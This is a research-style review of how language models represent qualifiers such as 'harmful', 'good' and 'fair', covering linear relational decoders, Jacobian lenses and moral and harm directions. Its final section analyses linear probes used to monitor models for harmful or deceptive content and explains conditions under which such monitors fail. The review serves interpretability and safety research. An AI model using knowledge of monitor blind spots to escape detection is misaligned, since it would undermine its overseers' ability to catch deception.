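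Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether the constant b is needed. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone matched GPT-J's answer 90% of the time and the full affine map 95%. On other relations, the matrix alone scored 40% and the affine map 61%. Adding a constant vector without a matrix failed on word forms. But for the relation between things and their colours in Llama-7B, a constant vector alone scored 45%, the matrix alone 19%, and the two together 70%. Neither a constant vector alone nor a matrix alone fits every relation, even within one model.

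Copying could explain the word-form result. "Smallest" starts with "small", so a decoder that only has to predict the first token may succeed by repeating the word it was given. Xia and Kalita checked for this and found that their matrices consistently preferred the correct form to the bare stem. They didn't run a causal test.

### Shared properties

If each relation had its own operator, a decoder for one relation should work poorly on another. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two ways.

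They began with compression. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so 47 full matrices contain about 788 million. Christ and colleagues instead built every matrix as a weighted sum of a few small shared matrices, much as Paccanaro and Hinton had suggested. One more shared matrix compresses the hidden state before this step, another expands the result afterwards, and a third computes the weights from a vector for the relation. With eight small matrices of 100 × 100 entries, the whole system has about 932,000 parameters. Versions with fewer than a million scored better than the 47 separate Jacobian decoders, which averaged 0.41. (This is lower than the 0.59 above partly because Christ and colleagues counted agreement with the true answer and not with the model's answer.)

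Compression this strong suggests that the decoders have much in common, but the scores come from facts used in training. For 34 of the 47 relations, the compressed decoders did at least as well on held-out facts as a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer.

The second test was to apply each decoder to the subjects of every other relation, and many of the swaps worked. Three relations in the data link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to the gender the model associates with them. Their decoders were interchangeable, with scores around 0.65, and the occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristics decoder did. A decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "smallest" and "small" begin with the same letter. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract coarse properties, such as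 gender or country, from whatever subject they receive.

Some of this transfer may have an even simpler explanation. The gender relations have only two possible answers, so a decoder that ignored its input and always gave the more common one would score at least 50% on every relation where that answer was the majority, including relations it wasn't built from. A score of 0.65 isn't far above that.

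The compressed system could also produce decoders for unseen relations, but for ordinary relations this worked only when the training set contained a nearly interchangeable one. It did much better on arithmetic, averaging 0.96 on unseen operations of the form "number plus 6". A researcher who has fitted a map to "harmful" should therefore try it on "dangerous", "illegal" and "unpleasant" too. If it works equally well on all of them, it has captured something like badness in general.

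### Reading a subject without the relation

A newer method leaves out the relation altogether. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed what they call the Jacobian lens, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ it is the average

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand varied prompts, all token positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. The fraction is the Jacobian from the hidden state at position t in layer ℓ to the final-layer state at position t′. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores, as the model's last step does, gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

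The lens gives each word in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the hidden states. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. They then swapped the state's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model said "Rugby". In tests like this across 14 categories, the new word was among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

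Another of their results shows a risk in fitting maps by squared error. They split each vector for a whole concept into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part had only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size. A map for "harmful" could therefore predict more than 90% of the variance in the hidden states and still miss most of what determines the model's words.

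Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of "France". Once that concept is active, the model can retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent without rebuilding its representation of France for each question.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, used a version of the lens to explain why relation decoders work so unevenly. On the open model OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for countries' capitals. They then computed Jacobians from a single neutral prompt, "{} is known for", filled in with entities of the same type as the subject. This entity lens is computed without using the relation to be tested.

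For each of 28 relations, they measured how highly the lens ranked the model's eventual answer. These rankings correlated with the decoders' faithfulness at ρ = 0.74. (ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the relations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The lens's rankings alone therefore predicted fairly well which relations would have good linear decoders. Across the seven models tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. In three of them, an older and simpler lens predicted faithfulness better, clearly in Qwen3 8B Base (0.79 against 0.66) and only slightly in GPT-J and Mistral 7B.

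The number of possible answers explains most of the exceptions. Decoders for the gender of a name did better than the lens predicted because there are only two possible answers. Decoders for people's parents did worse because there are hundreds, each fitting about one person. The decoder scores are somewhat inflated because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β on the same subjects they used for scoring.

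Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts between decoders. A decoder consists of a constant and a part that depends on the subject, βWs. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the decoder for capitals gave the right answer 12 times. When they replaced its βWs with the one from the decoder for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals. The constant alone named none. The same swap between the decoders for sport and playing position also made little difference for 24 athletes.

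In these cases the matrix seems to extract the model's information about the subject, while the constant selects the kind of answer. This matches matrix binding, in which all qualifiers share one matrix and differ only in what they add. However, the test covered only two pairs of relations, and the relations within each pair were closely related. If "harmful" and "cheap" behaved the same way, each would appear to have its own matrix, but the two matrices would be the same.

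Nobody can yet say whether they do, because Rohweder and colleagues left out every relation whose subjects are adjectives, other words or personal characteristics. They did so because a prompt like "Small is known for" makes no sense. The excluded relations include sentiment, the one most relevant to evaluative words.

### A theory of why decoding is linear

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits these findings. In this theory, the vector for a person is a sum of parts, one for each fact, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. When a question is about a particular relation, a small nonlinear network selects the matching part. The network has to be nonlinear because it must respond to the relation as well as the person. If the relation is fixed, the selection is always the same, so a matrix can do it.

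They proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way with vectors whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. They then trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, vectors of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall, but at least 512 were needed when the subjects' vectors stayed at random values. To test whether the network was a general selector, they froze it and wrote new, invented facts into the subjects' vectors. The network recalled many of the new facts without retraining.

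When the vectors were too short, 78 to 84% of the model's errors were true facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, as we would expect if the vector contained all the facts and the model had failed to select the right one.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used linear maps to read facts about people, companies and other entities from the hidden states of five models. On a standard set of facts from Wikipedia, maps in three models gave the right first token 53 to 55% of the time, against 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common one. But the researchers didn't intervene in these models, so we don't know whether the models select facts the way the theory describes.

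The theory could be extended to qualifiers, though this is speculation because Ravfogel and colleagues studied only facts about entities. The vector for "chemical" might already include the harm that chemicals typically do, and "harmful" might select that part and strengthen it, much as the copying matrix does in the four-place example. "Harmful" would then be a real operator, but it would add no information of its own about burns or reputations.

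### Why asking "is this harmful?" can't reveal an operator

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B what language and tense a sentence was in, whether it was true, and whether it was subjective. The last two questions come close to evaluation. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from its hidden state for the sentence without the question. The probe had to match the probabilities of all the possible answers, not only the most likely one.

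In the middle layers, the probes predicted both models' answers about truth well, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as the best score.) For subjectivity, the score was 0.88 in Llama but 0.50 in Gemma, no better than a probe trained on shuffled data. Probes for truth and subjectivity worked best in the middle layers, while those for language and tense already worked in early ones. Asking the models to answer "valid" or "invalid" instead of "true" or "false" made little difference in Llama but a considerable one in Gemma, especially in its early layers.

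A good probe score doesn't mean that the model understands the question. Llama's own answers about subjectivity scored 0.63 against human labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always giving the most common label. The probe had learned to predict answers that were themselves unreliable. Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every sentence. Valer and colleagues measure this problem with a collapse score,

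1 − H(average answer) + average of H(answer)

where H is the uncertainty of a set of probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model confidently says "yes" to half of the sentences and "no" to the rest, the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If it says "yes" to all of them, the score is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity.

They also tried Jacobian decoders, which took about 30 minutes per relation in a single layer and generally did worse. On the subjectivity question, the prompts this method needs made Llama answer "False" most of the time.

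Even a perfect result on such a question couldn't show an operator. Valer and colleagues' probe has one vector and one constant for each answer. For a yes-or-no question, its formula simplifies to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

where w is the "yes" vector minus the "no" vector, and c is the difference between their constants. Only one direction, w, matters. The same thing happens to a Jacobian decoder with a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. If u is the difference between the vectors that score "yes" and "no" as next words, the decoder compares the two answers using u·(βWs + b). This equals (βWᵀu)·s plus a constant (leaving aside the final rescaling), so all 16.8 million entries of W collapse into the single direction Wᵀu.

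In the four-place example, the operator turned "chemical" into (2, 0, 2, 0), with all the damage to health, while addition gave (2, 0, 1, 1), with the damage split between health and reputation. A probe for harm along (0, 0, 1, 1) gives 2 for both because it measures only the total damage. Asking "is this harmful?" therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts.

The question "what does it damage, health or reputation?" would distinguish the two vectors here, because the first clearly points to health and the second doesn't clearly point to either. But in a real model the answer might come from the noun alone, since most people could guess that a chemical is more likely to damage health than reputation even if nobody had called it harmful.

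A relation decoder also differs from a qualifier operator in what it returns. A decoder takes the hidden state of a thing, such as chlorine, and returns an answer about it as a final-layer state, which the model can convert into a word. An operator should take the state of "chemical" and return a state for "harmful chemical" in the same layer. The new state must still represent a chemical, so that later layers can use it to answer other questions, such as whether it is a liquid. We therefore can't infer anything about the rank of W − I for a qualifier from the rank of a decoder's matrix, part of which only translates between a middle layer and the final one.

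Jacobians could also help estimate an operator. Let e be the noun's starting vector, before any information from "harmful" has reached it. Let G(e) be its state in a later layer when the text has a neutral adjective, and H(e) its state when the text has "harmful". On the additive account, H(e) − G(e) is the same for every noun, so G and H have the same Jacobian. If an affine operator connects them, with H(e) = WG(e) + b, then the Jacobian of H is W times the Jacobian of G, and one can solve for W if the Jacobian of G is invertible. None of the studies above did this. The resulting map might fail on real nouns, because Jacobians describe small changes in arbitrary directions, which produce vectors that don't belong to any noun.

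### Checks for a claimed "harmful" operator

The problems with relation decoders suggest five checks on any claim to have found an operator for "harmful", whether by regression or from Jacobians.

1. Test the map on held-out nouns, including whole kinds of noun. These nouns should play no part in choosing the layer, the rank or a scaling factor such as β. The map should predict their hidden states better than the average displacement does, and by a larger margin than a map for "electronic" achieves.

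2. Compare it with the most common answer. On OLMo-3-7B, the model's predicted first token for a person's university was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a decoder that always said "University" would have scored 59%. If most of the test nouns are substances, a map that always produces damage to health will look accurate too. The test should have similar numbers of nouns for each kind of harm, and the results should be reported for each kind separately.

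3. Swap maps between qualifiers. The map for "harmful" should predict "harmful chemical" better than the maps for "cheap", "dangerous" and "bad" do. If the one for "cheap" does equally well, both describe what happens to a noun after any adjective. If the one for "bad" does, the map has probably captured general badness. It is also worth combining the matrix for "cheap" with the constant for "harmful", as Rohweder and colleagues did with capitals and largest cities. If this hybrid predicts "harmful chemical" as well as the original, only the constant is specific to "harmful", and matrix binding is the better description.

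4. Try a reader that is blind to the qualifier. A lens computed without the word "harmful" can show what the model already associates with "chemical" and "rumour". If it predicts the kind of harm as well as the map does, then the map's apparent knowledge of harm comes from the nouns. This wouldn't rule out an operator, because selecting a harm that the noun already implies is still an operation on the noun. It would show that "harmful" didn't supply the difference between burns and lost jobs.

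5. Intervene. Take a text that mentions a chemical without calling it harmful, replace the noun's hidden state with the map's prediction, and let the model continue. The continuation should mention the right kind of harm more often than it does after adding the average displacement, or after adding the displacement that belongs to "rumour". As an upper limit, the researcher can insert the real hidden state from "harmful chemical". Other facts about the chemical should stay the same. Ravfogel and colleagues scored their interventions on both counts, by whether the targeted fact changed and whether the others didn't. The choice of layer matters here as well. Hernandez and colleagues point out that if the replacement comes too late, other tokens will already have copied information from the original state, and even inserting the real one may have little effect.

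## What has been measured for good, fair and harmful

No published study up to late 2026 seems to have fitted a map from a language model's hidden states for plain nouns to its hidden states for phrases with "good", "fair" or "harmful". Baroni and Zamparelli fitted matrices for "good" and "nice" in 2010, but on word counts. The evidence about these words in language models is therefore indirect.

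The nearest experiments on transformers don't settle whether words like "good" and "harmful" act as operators. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) usually predicted a phrase's vector best with a weighted sum of the vectors of its two halves plus a constant, but it used the same weights for every phrase. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* included no evaluative adjectives. Among its colour words, "maroon" dominated the phrases that contained it in one model's embeddings, while "brown" had much less influence. Dhar and colleagues warn that their classifiers' success on adjective-noun inferences doesn't show that the models use the information the classifiers rely on.

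Other studies look for directions that represent kinds of value, such as moral or economic value, or kinds of harm. Most find that the directions share one component and that each also has a component specific to its kind. An operator for "harmful" would produce this pattern, but so would other mechanisms.

### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction seemed to capture positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They used a template in which a speaker thought a movie was, for example, incredible or horrible, and recorded the hidden states at the adjective. Five methods of finding the direction gave similar results, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Removing the direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on real movie reviews.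 Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at the commas alone, where the model had apparently stored a summary of the sentiment so far.

The direction also responded to negation. In GPT-2 small, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" started out negative and became positive in later layers. Between 78% and 100% of 27 such examples flipped, depending on the method.

Tigges and colleagues also tried using two or three dimensions instead of one. On real reviews, replacing the sentiment component with that of an opposite review reversed the model's prediction 53.5% of the time with one dimension, 49% with two and 39.4% with three. This looks like evidence against anything more complicated than a direction, but only for movies, because the template's only noun was "movie" and the real reviews were about movies too. If "good" affects "knife" differently from "movie", this experiment couldn't have detected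 it, and the extra dimensions would have had little to capture except noise.

### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They began with 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, and wrote four versions of each, from grammatically correct to full of errors, for a total of 68. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar unchanged and added an object at one of four price levels. In one group, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a $7,500 Omega.

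People rated the first set for morality and grammar on scales from −10 to 10, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). For Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, the correlation was 0.46. For grammar, the model gave −3.77 to a correctly written sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. On the second set, its economic and moral ratings correlated at 0.73. Cho and colleagues call this confusion value entanglement.

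| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with human moral ratings | Economic ratings: with real prices | Economic ratings: with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

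The last three models in the table judged grammar almost independently of morality, but morality still affected their economic ratings. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern. A single "good" that affected every judgement equally wouldn't produce both patterns. The number of parameters didn't predict how entangled a model was.

Entanglement also ran mostly one way. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 and hardly changed with the number of grammatical errors.

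The economic result is harder to interpret than the grammatical one. Cho and colleagues compared the models' economic ratings with retail prices and didn't ask people to rate the objects, so it's unclear whether people would show some of the same bias. Both sets contain only 17 different actions, so the moral side of every correlation depends on far fewer than 68 independent cases.

Cho and colleagues built a direction in the models' hidden states for each kind of value. For morality, they subtracted the average hidden state of 48 sentences about bad acts from that of 48 sentences about good acts. They did the same with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and with expensive and cheap objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. Scores along the moral direction correlated with human ratings of 464 other scenarios. Scores along the economic direction correlated with the prices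 of other objects at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.49 in Mistral-Small 24B. None of the directions tracked the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

Across the 68 sentences, scores along the moral and grammatical directions in Qwen2.5 7B correlated at up to 0.75, depending on the layer. The moral and economic scores correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, so anything the two kinds of value share isn't represented the same way throughout the model.

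Correlated scores don't necessarily mean that the directions are close, since two perpendicular directions give correlated scores if sentences that are high on one tend to be high on the other. But overlapping directions could explain the asymmetry, because only one of the scores may be contaminated even though the angle between the directions is the same from either side. Suppose moral content is the first axis and grammar is the second, the moral direction is (1, 0), and the grammar direction is (0.6, 0.8). The moral score then depends only on moral content, while the grammar score is 0.6 times the moral content plus 0.8 times the grammar.

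Cho and colleagues also tried removing each hidden state's component along the moral direction. This had no reliable effect, so they reversed the component's sign instead. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the agreement with human moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. It also improved the grammatical and economic ratings. At the best layer, the correlation between economic ratings and prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

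This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but the improved correlation with price is odd. If the rating were just the price plus a moral bias, and the direction carried the whole bias, reversing the direction would make the model undervalue objects in kind sentences instead of overvaluing them, and the correlation would stay the same. The improvement suggests that the reversed component cancelled moral information stored elsewhere, which fits Cho and colleagues' guess that models may represent morality redundantly.

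None of this is evidence against an operator for "good". An operator has to change "deed", "sentence" and "watch" differently, but the changes don't have to be perpendicular. A matrix could move "sentence" mainly towards correct grammar and slightly towards moral approval. But overlap between the changes makes an operator harder to detect, because a single direction will fit all three nouns moderately well.

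The results aren't evidence for an operator either, because the experiment measured how much value the model assigned to things and didn't compare nouns with and without "good". The moral direction could still be useful for that comparison. Geach's good burglar, for example, is skilled but not virtuous. If the model represents skill and virtue separately, adding "good" should move "burglar" much less along the moral direction than it moves "nurse". If it doesn't, "good burglar" should move towards moral approval too.

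### Fairness and its neighbours

Research on "fair" mostly uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral judgement into basic concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six concerns in small open models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from paired neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, so the relationships between their directions are more interesting than their accuracy.

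In a middle layer of the model with about 1 billion parameters, the fairness direction had cosines of 0.20 to 0.29 with the directions for the other five moral concerns. The average cosine over all pairs of moral concerns was 0.26, compared with only 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, when Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for them in the same way. So the moral directions overlap somewhat, although each is mostly distinct.

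The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects the cosine. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of 40 neutral sentences, instead of matched sentences for each concept, the average cosine rose to 0.53. This was twice the moral figure and came entirely from the design. The moral probes avoided this problem, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't test whether their common part is about morality or just about emotionally charged events.

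The directions also depend on who wrote the sentences. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set from vignettes that psychologists had written and validated. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the fairness directions from the two sets had a cosine of only 0.14. By the same method, directions for different concerns within the original dataset had a cosine of about 0.41. The second set is noisy because it has only five vignettes per concern, but a direction labelled "fairness" may still reflect the style of its examples as much as fairness.

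Reblitz-Richardson used dilemmas to test whether a model combines moral concerns by adding them. In one scenario, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient a painkiller, which sets care against authority. The study used 20 scenarios for each of the 15 possible pairs of concerns and trained a new probe for each pair. If the model added the two concerns, the new probe's direction should lie close to the plane containing the two concerns' original directions. That plane accounted for about 12% of the new direction's squared length, compared with 4.4% for planes from unrelated pairs of concerns and an expected 0.1% for a random plane.

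The dilemmas therefore decompose only partly. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% could represent the conflict itself, but also thinks that much of it is explained by a difference in style, because the dilemmas are little stories while the original sentences are plain statements. Noise would add to the remainder, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs for more than 2,000 parameters.

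Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied more models, 14 from four families. They compared each concern with the others, or with breaches of ordinary social norms, and tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions separated the posts better than chance in all seven base models, so the distinctions exist before models learn to follow instructions. Some separations were weak, though. Yu and colleagues report only that each one exceeded 0.55 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

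Yu and colleagues compared fairness with care, loyalty and other moral concerns. This removes whatever the concerns have in common, so their directions mainly capture what is specific to each one. Reblitz-Richardson compared fairness with neutral text, which keeps the common part. Both designs are valid, but they would give different impressions of how unified morality is in the same model.

The specific parts may divide further. Yu and colleagues looked for finer features with sparse autoencoders and, in Llama-3.1-8B, found separate groups of care features for physical suffering and emotional distress. This is close to the difference between a harmful chemical and a harmful rumour. But as with "good", neither study put the adjective in front of nouns, so we don't yet know whether "fair trial" and "fair price" involve the same change.

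### Harm in general and harm in particular

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 subcategories of harmful request, such as racial hate and employment scams, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe directions, which looks like very strong evidence for a single "harmful" direction. If the probe vectors have similar lengths, the 95% figure implies an average cosine of about 0.95 between them.

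But all 55 probes apparently used the same ten harmless requests for comparison, and a similar design inflated the cosines in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment. For k directions of equal length with an average cosine of c, the main shared direction accounts for about (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of the total. With 55 directions and a cosine of 0.53, that is 54%, so a shared baseline of that strength wouldn't explain the whole result. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so every probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart. Accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out examples to 0.65 on new datasets, as one would expect if the probes had partly done this.

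Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still highly accurate, so even for a single subcategory, one direction didn't hold all the information that distinguished harmful requests.

In September 2026, Park, Jeong and colleagues improved the comparison in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* by pairing every harmful request with its own harmless counterpart, such as a fake invoice scheme with a proper invoicing process. They used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Following Zhao and colleagues, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each request. The average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests in a category gave that category's direction. A further set of pairs, drawn from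 all the categories, gave a general harm direction.

They then split each category direction v into a multiple of the general direction and a remainder, which they call the category residual:

residual = v − (v·g)g

where g is the general direction scaled to length 1. The residual is always perpendicular to g, but this is a consequence of the formula and not a discovery about the model. Any vector can be split this way, including one that an operator produced. In the four-place example, "harmful" moves "chemical" by (0, 0, 2, 0), and the average direction is (0, 0, 1, 1). The formula divides the displacement into (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1), although the matrix never added two such vectors.

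Park, Jeong and colleagues tested whether the residuals represent harm or just the topic by adding them to the hidden states of harmless instructions and asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the share of "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, including those for fraud and malware, had little or none. The three models ranked the categories in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So the residuals seem to represent harm themselves for some categories, but may represent only the topic for others.

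The split also doesn't last from one layer to the next. When Park, Jeong and colleagues added a residual in one layer, hidden states in later layers usually became more similar to those layers' general harm directions. Adding random directions perpendicular to general harm had a smaller effect. The model apparently computes part of its general harm representation from the specific kind of harm. A researcher who measured only a late layer might conclude that "harmful" always adds much the same thing, even if the kinds of harm were more distinct in earlier layers.

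Park, Jeong and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model declined the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Their directions could therefore partly represent the decision to decline.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

At least three mechanisms would give different kinds of harm a shared part and a specific part.

- **Added directions.** "Harmful" adds one vector for harm in general and another for each kind of harm that applies. Every noun of the same kind gets the same displacement.
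- **A low-rank operator.** The displacement depends on the noun itself and not only on its kind.
- **Separate senses.** The model treats "harmful" as two or more words with related meanings, roughly "injurious" and "damaging to reputation", and chooses one of them for each phrase. Each sense has a fixed vector, and the shared part is whatever the vectors have in common.

For a purely physical noun like "chemical" and a purely social one like "rumour", all three can predict the same displacements. The four-place example shows which other nouns would distinguish the three. The first two places give how physical and how social the noun is, and the last two give damage to health and to standing. For added directions, the general vector is (0, 0, 1, 1), the physical one is (0, 0, 1, −1) and the social one is (0, 0, −1, 1).

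| Noun | Added directions | Operator | Separate senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chemical", (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| "rumour", (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| "vapour", (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| "letter", (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 2) |

"Vapour" is half as physical as "chemical", so the operator moves it half as far, while the other two mechanisms move it the full distance. All three predictions differ for "letter", which is fully physical and fully social.

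Useful data would therefore include many nouns of the same kind that differ in degree, and many nouns that belong to two kinds. If the operator account is right, differences between chemicals' displacements should be predictable from their hidden states, even for chemicals held out from the fitting. If the model uses separate senses, displacements for nouns like "letter" should fall into two clusters with few in between.

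The results have to be reported separately for each phrase because an average can hide how individual letters moved. If half the letters moved by (0, 0, 2, 0) and half by (0, 0, 0, 2), the average would be (0, 0, 1, 1), which is exactly what added directions predict.

The accounts overlap. If the strength of each added direction varies linearly with the noun, the result is a low-rank affine map. Switching abruptly between senses as a noun gradually becomes more social requires a nonlinear operator. The best account may also differ between words. "The trial and the weather were fair" sounds like a joke because it uses two senses at once, while "the chemical and the rumour were harmful" sounds normal. At least for English speakers, then, separate senses explain "fair" better than they explain "harmful".

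Comparisons between nouns should keep the context the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested how 22 models responded when a detail was added to a moral dilemma, such as making the people at risk the decision-maker's own family. Nearly all the models became more likely to choose to break a moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The experiment tested choices about whole situations, not single qualifiers, but a similar detail before "harmful letter" could easily affect which harm the model represents.

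The studies of value and harm can't separate the three mechanisms because they average over whole sentences or requests. Averaging the examples in each category removes the differences between nouns within it, and an example that belongs to two categories has to be put in one. The number of categories also limits the rank these studies can find, because 11 category averages can't span more than 11 dimensions, however many the model uses.

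Park, Jeong and colleagues' dataset also has no plain noun to serve as the operator's input. Its matched requests often ask for different things, such as illegal cannabis in one and heirloom tomatoes in the other.

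## Using the result to monitor a model, with deception as the test case

A single linear probe can often flag harmful or deceptive content even if the qualifier is an operator. That is enough for monitoring, which doesn't require knowing which mechanism the model uses.

### What a linear monitor computes

A linear monitor is a probe that gives each hidden state h a score, w·h + c, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For a whole reply, it usually averages the scores of the tokens. If a qualifier turns h into Wh + b, it changes the noun's score by

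w·((W − I)h + b)

This is a single number for each noun. The monitor can detect the qualifier if the number is positive for every noun and large compared with the differences between the plain nouns' scores. The displacements can still point in different directions, as they did when one harm probe detected both "harmful chemical" and "harmful rumour".

The monitor fails if, for every choice of w, the qualifier raises the scores of some nouns and lowers the scores of others. This can happen when the same feature counts in favour of one noun and against another.

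### Good poison and good food

Being lethal makes something good as a poison but bad as a food. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state encodes the type of noun (+1 for a poison, −1 for a food) and another encodes lethality (+1 for lethal, −1 for harmless).

| Thing | Type | Lethality | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal poison | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Harmless poison | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lethal food | −1 | +1 | −1 |
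| Harmless food | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Goodness is the product of the other two columns. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form p × type + q × lethality + c. The scores of the two good things add up to 2c, because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores of the two bad things. No threshold can therefore have both good things above it and both bad things below it. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly, for example by classifying only the lethal poison as good.

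"Good" is still a simple operator. If plain nouns have a lethality of 0, it moves "poison" from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and "food" from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1). Its W − I copies the type into lethality and has rank one. The "harmful" operator has rank two, yet a linear probe can read its output, so an operator's rank doesn't determine whether a linear monitor will work. The monitor fails on "good" because the two displacements cancel, as they did for "not".

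A bilinear probe can solve the problem. It computes hᵀBh by multiplying the coordinates of h in pairs, weighting each product by an entry of the matrix B, and adding the results. One such probe is (type + lethality)², which is 4 for both good things and 0 for both bad ones.

A linear probe also works if the model has already computed the product and stored it in a third place, which models may do often. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Samuel Marks's observation that probes can commonly read the exclusive or (XOR) of two features from a language model. XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is true, so it carries the same information as the product. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one participant reported less clear preliminary results. Probes read a speaker's name and the sentiment of an Amazon review with over 90% accuracy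 each, but they reached at most 75% on the XOR of the two, which a probe can reach without a stored product. Another participant suggested that readable XORs are a by-product of interference, in which a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present.

A stored product also creates a risk that a probe meant to detect "good" will learn "harmless" instead. If all the training examples are foods, the two always occur together, and the probe may learn either one or a mixture. A probe that learned "harmless" would label good poisons as bad and bad poisons as good. In the toy model of *Compressed Computation*, the weights needed to read an XOR are about 2.4 times the length of those for a basic feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to learn the basic feature, which here is "harmless". The training data therefore need to include both foods and poisons.

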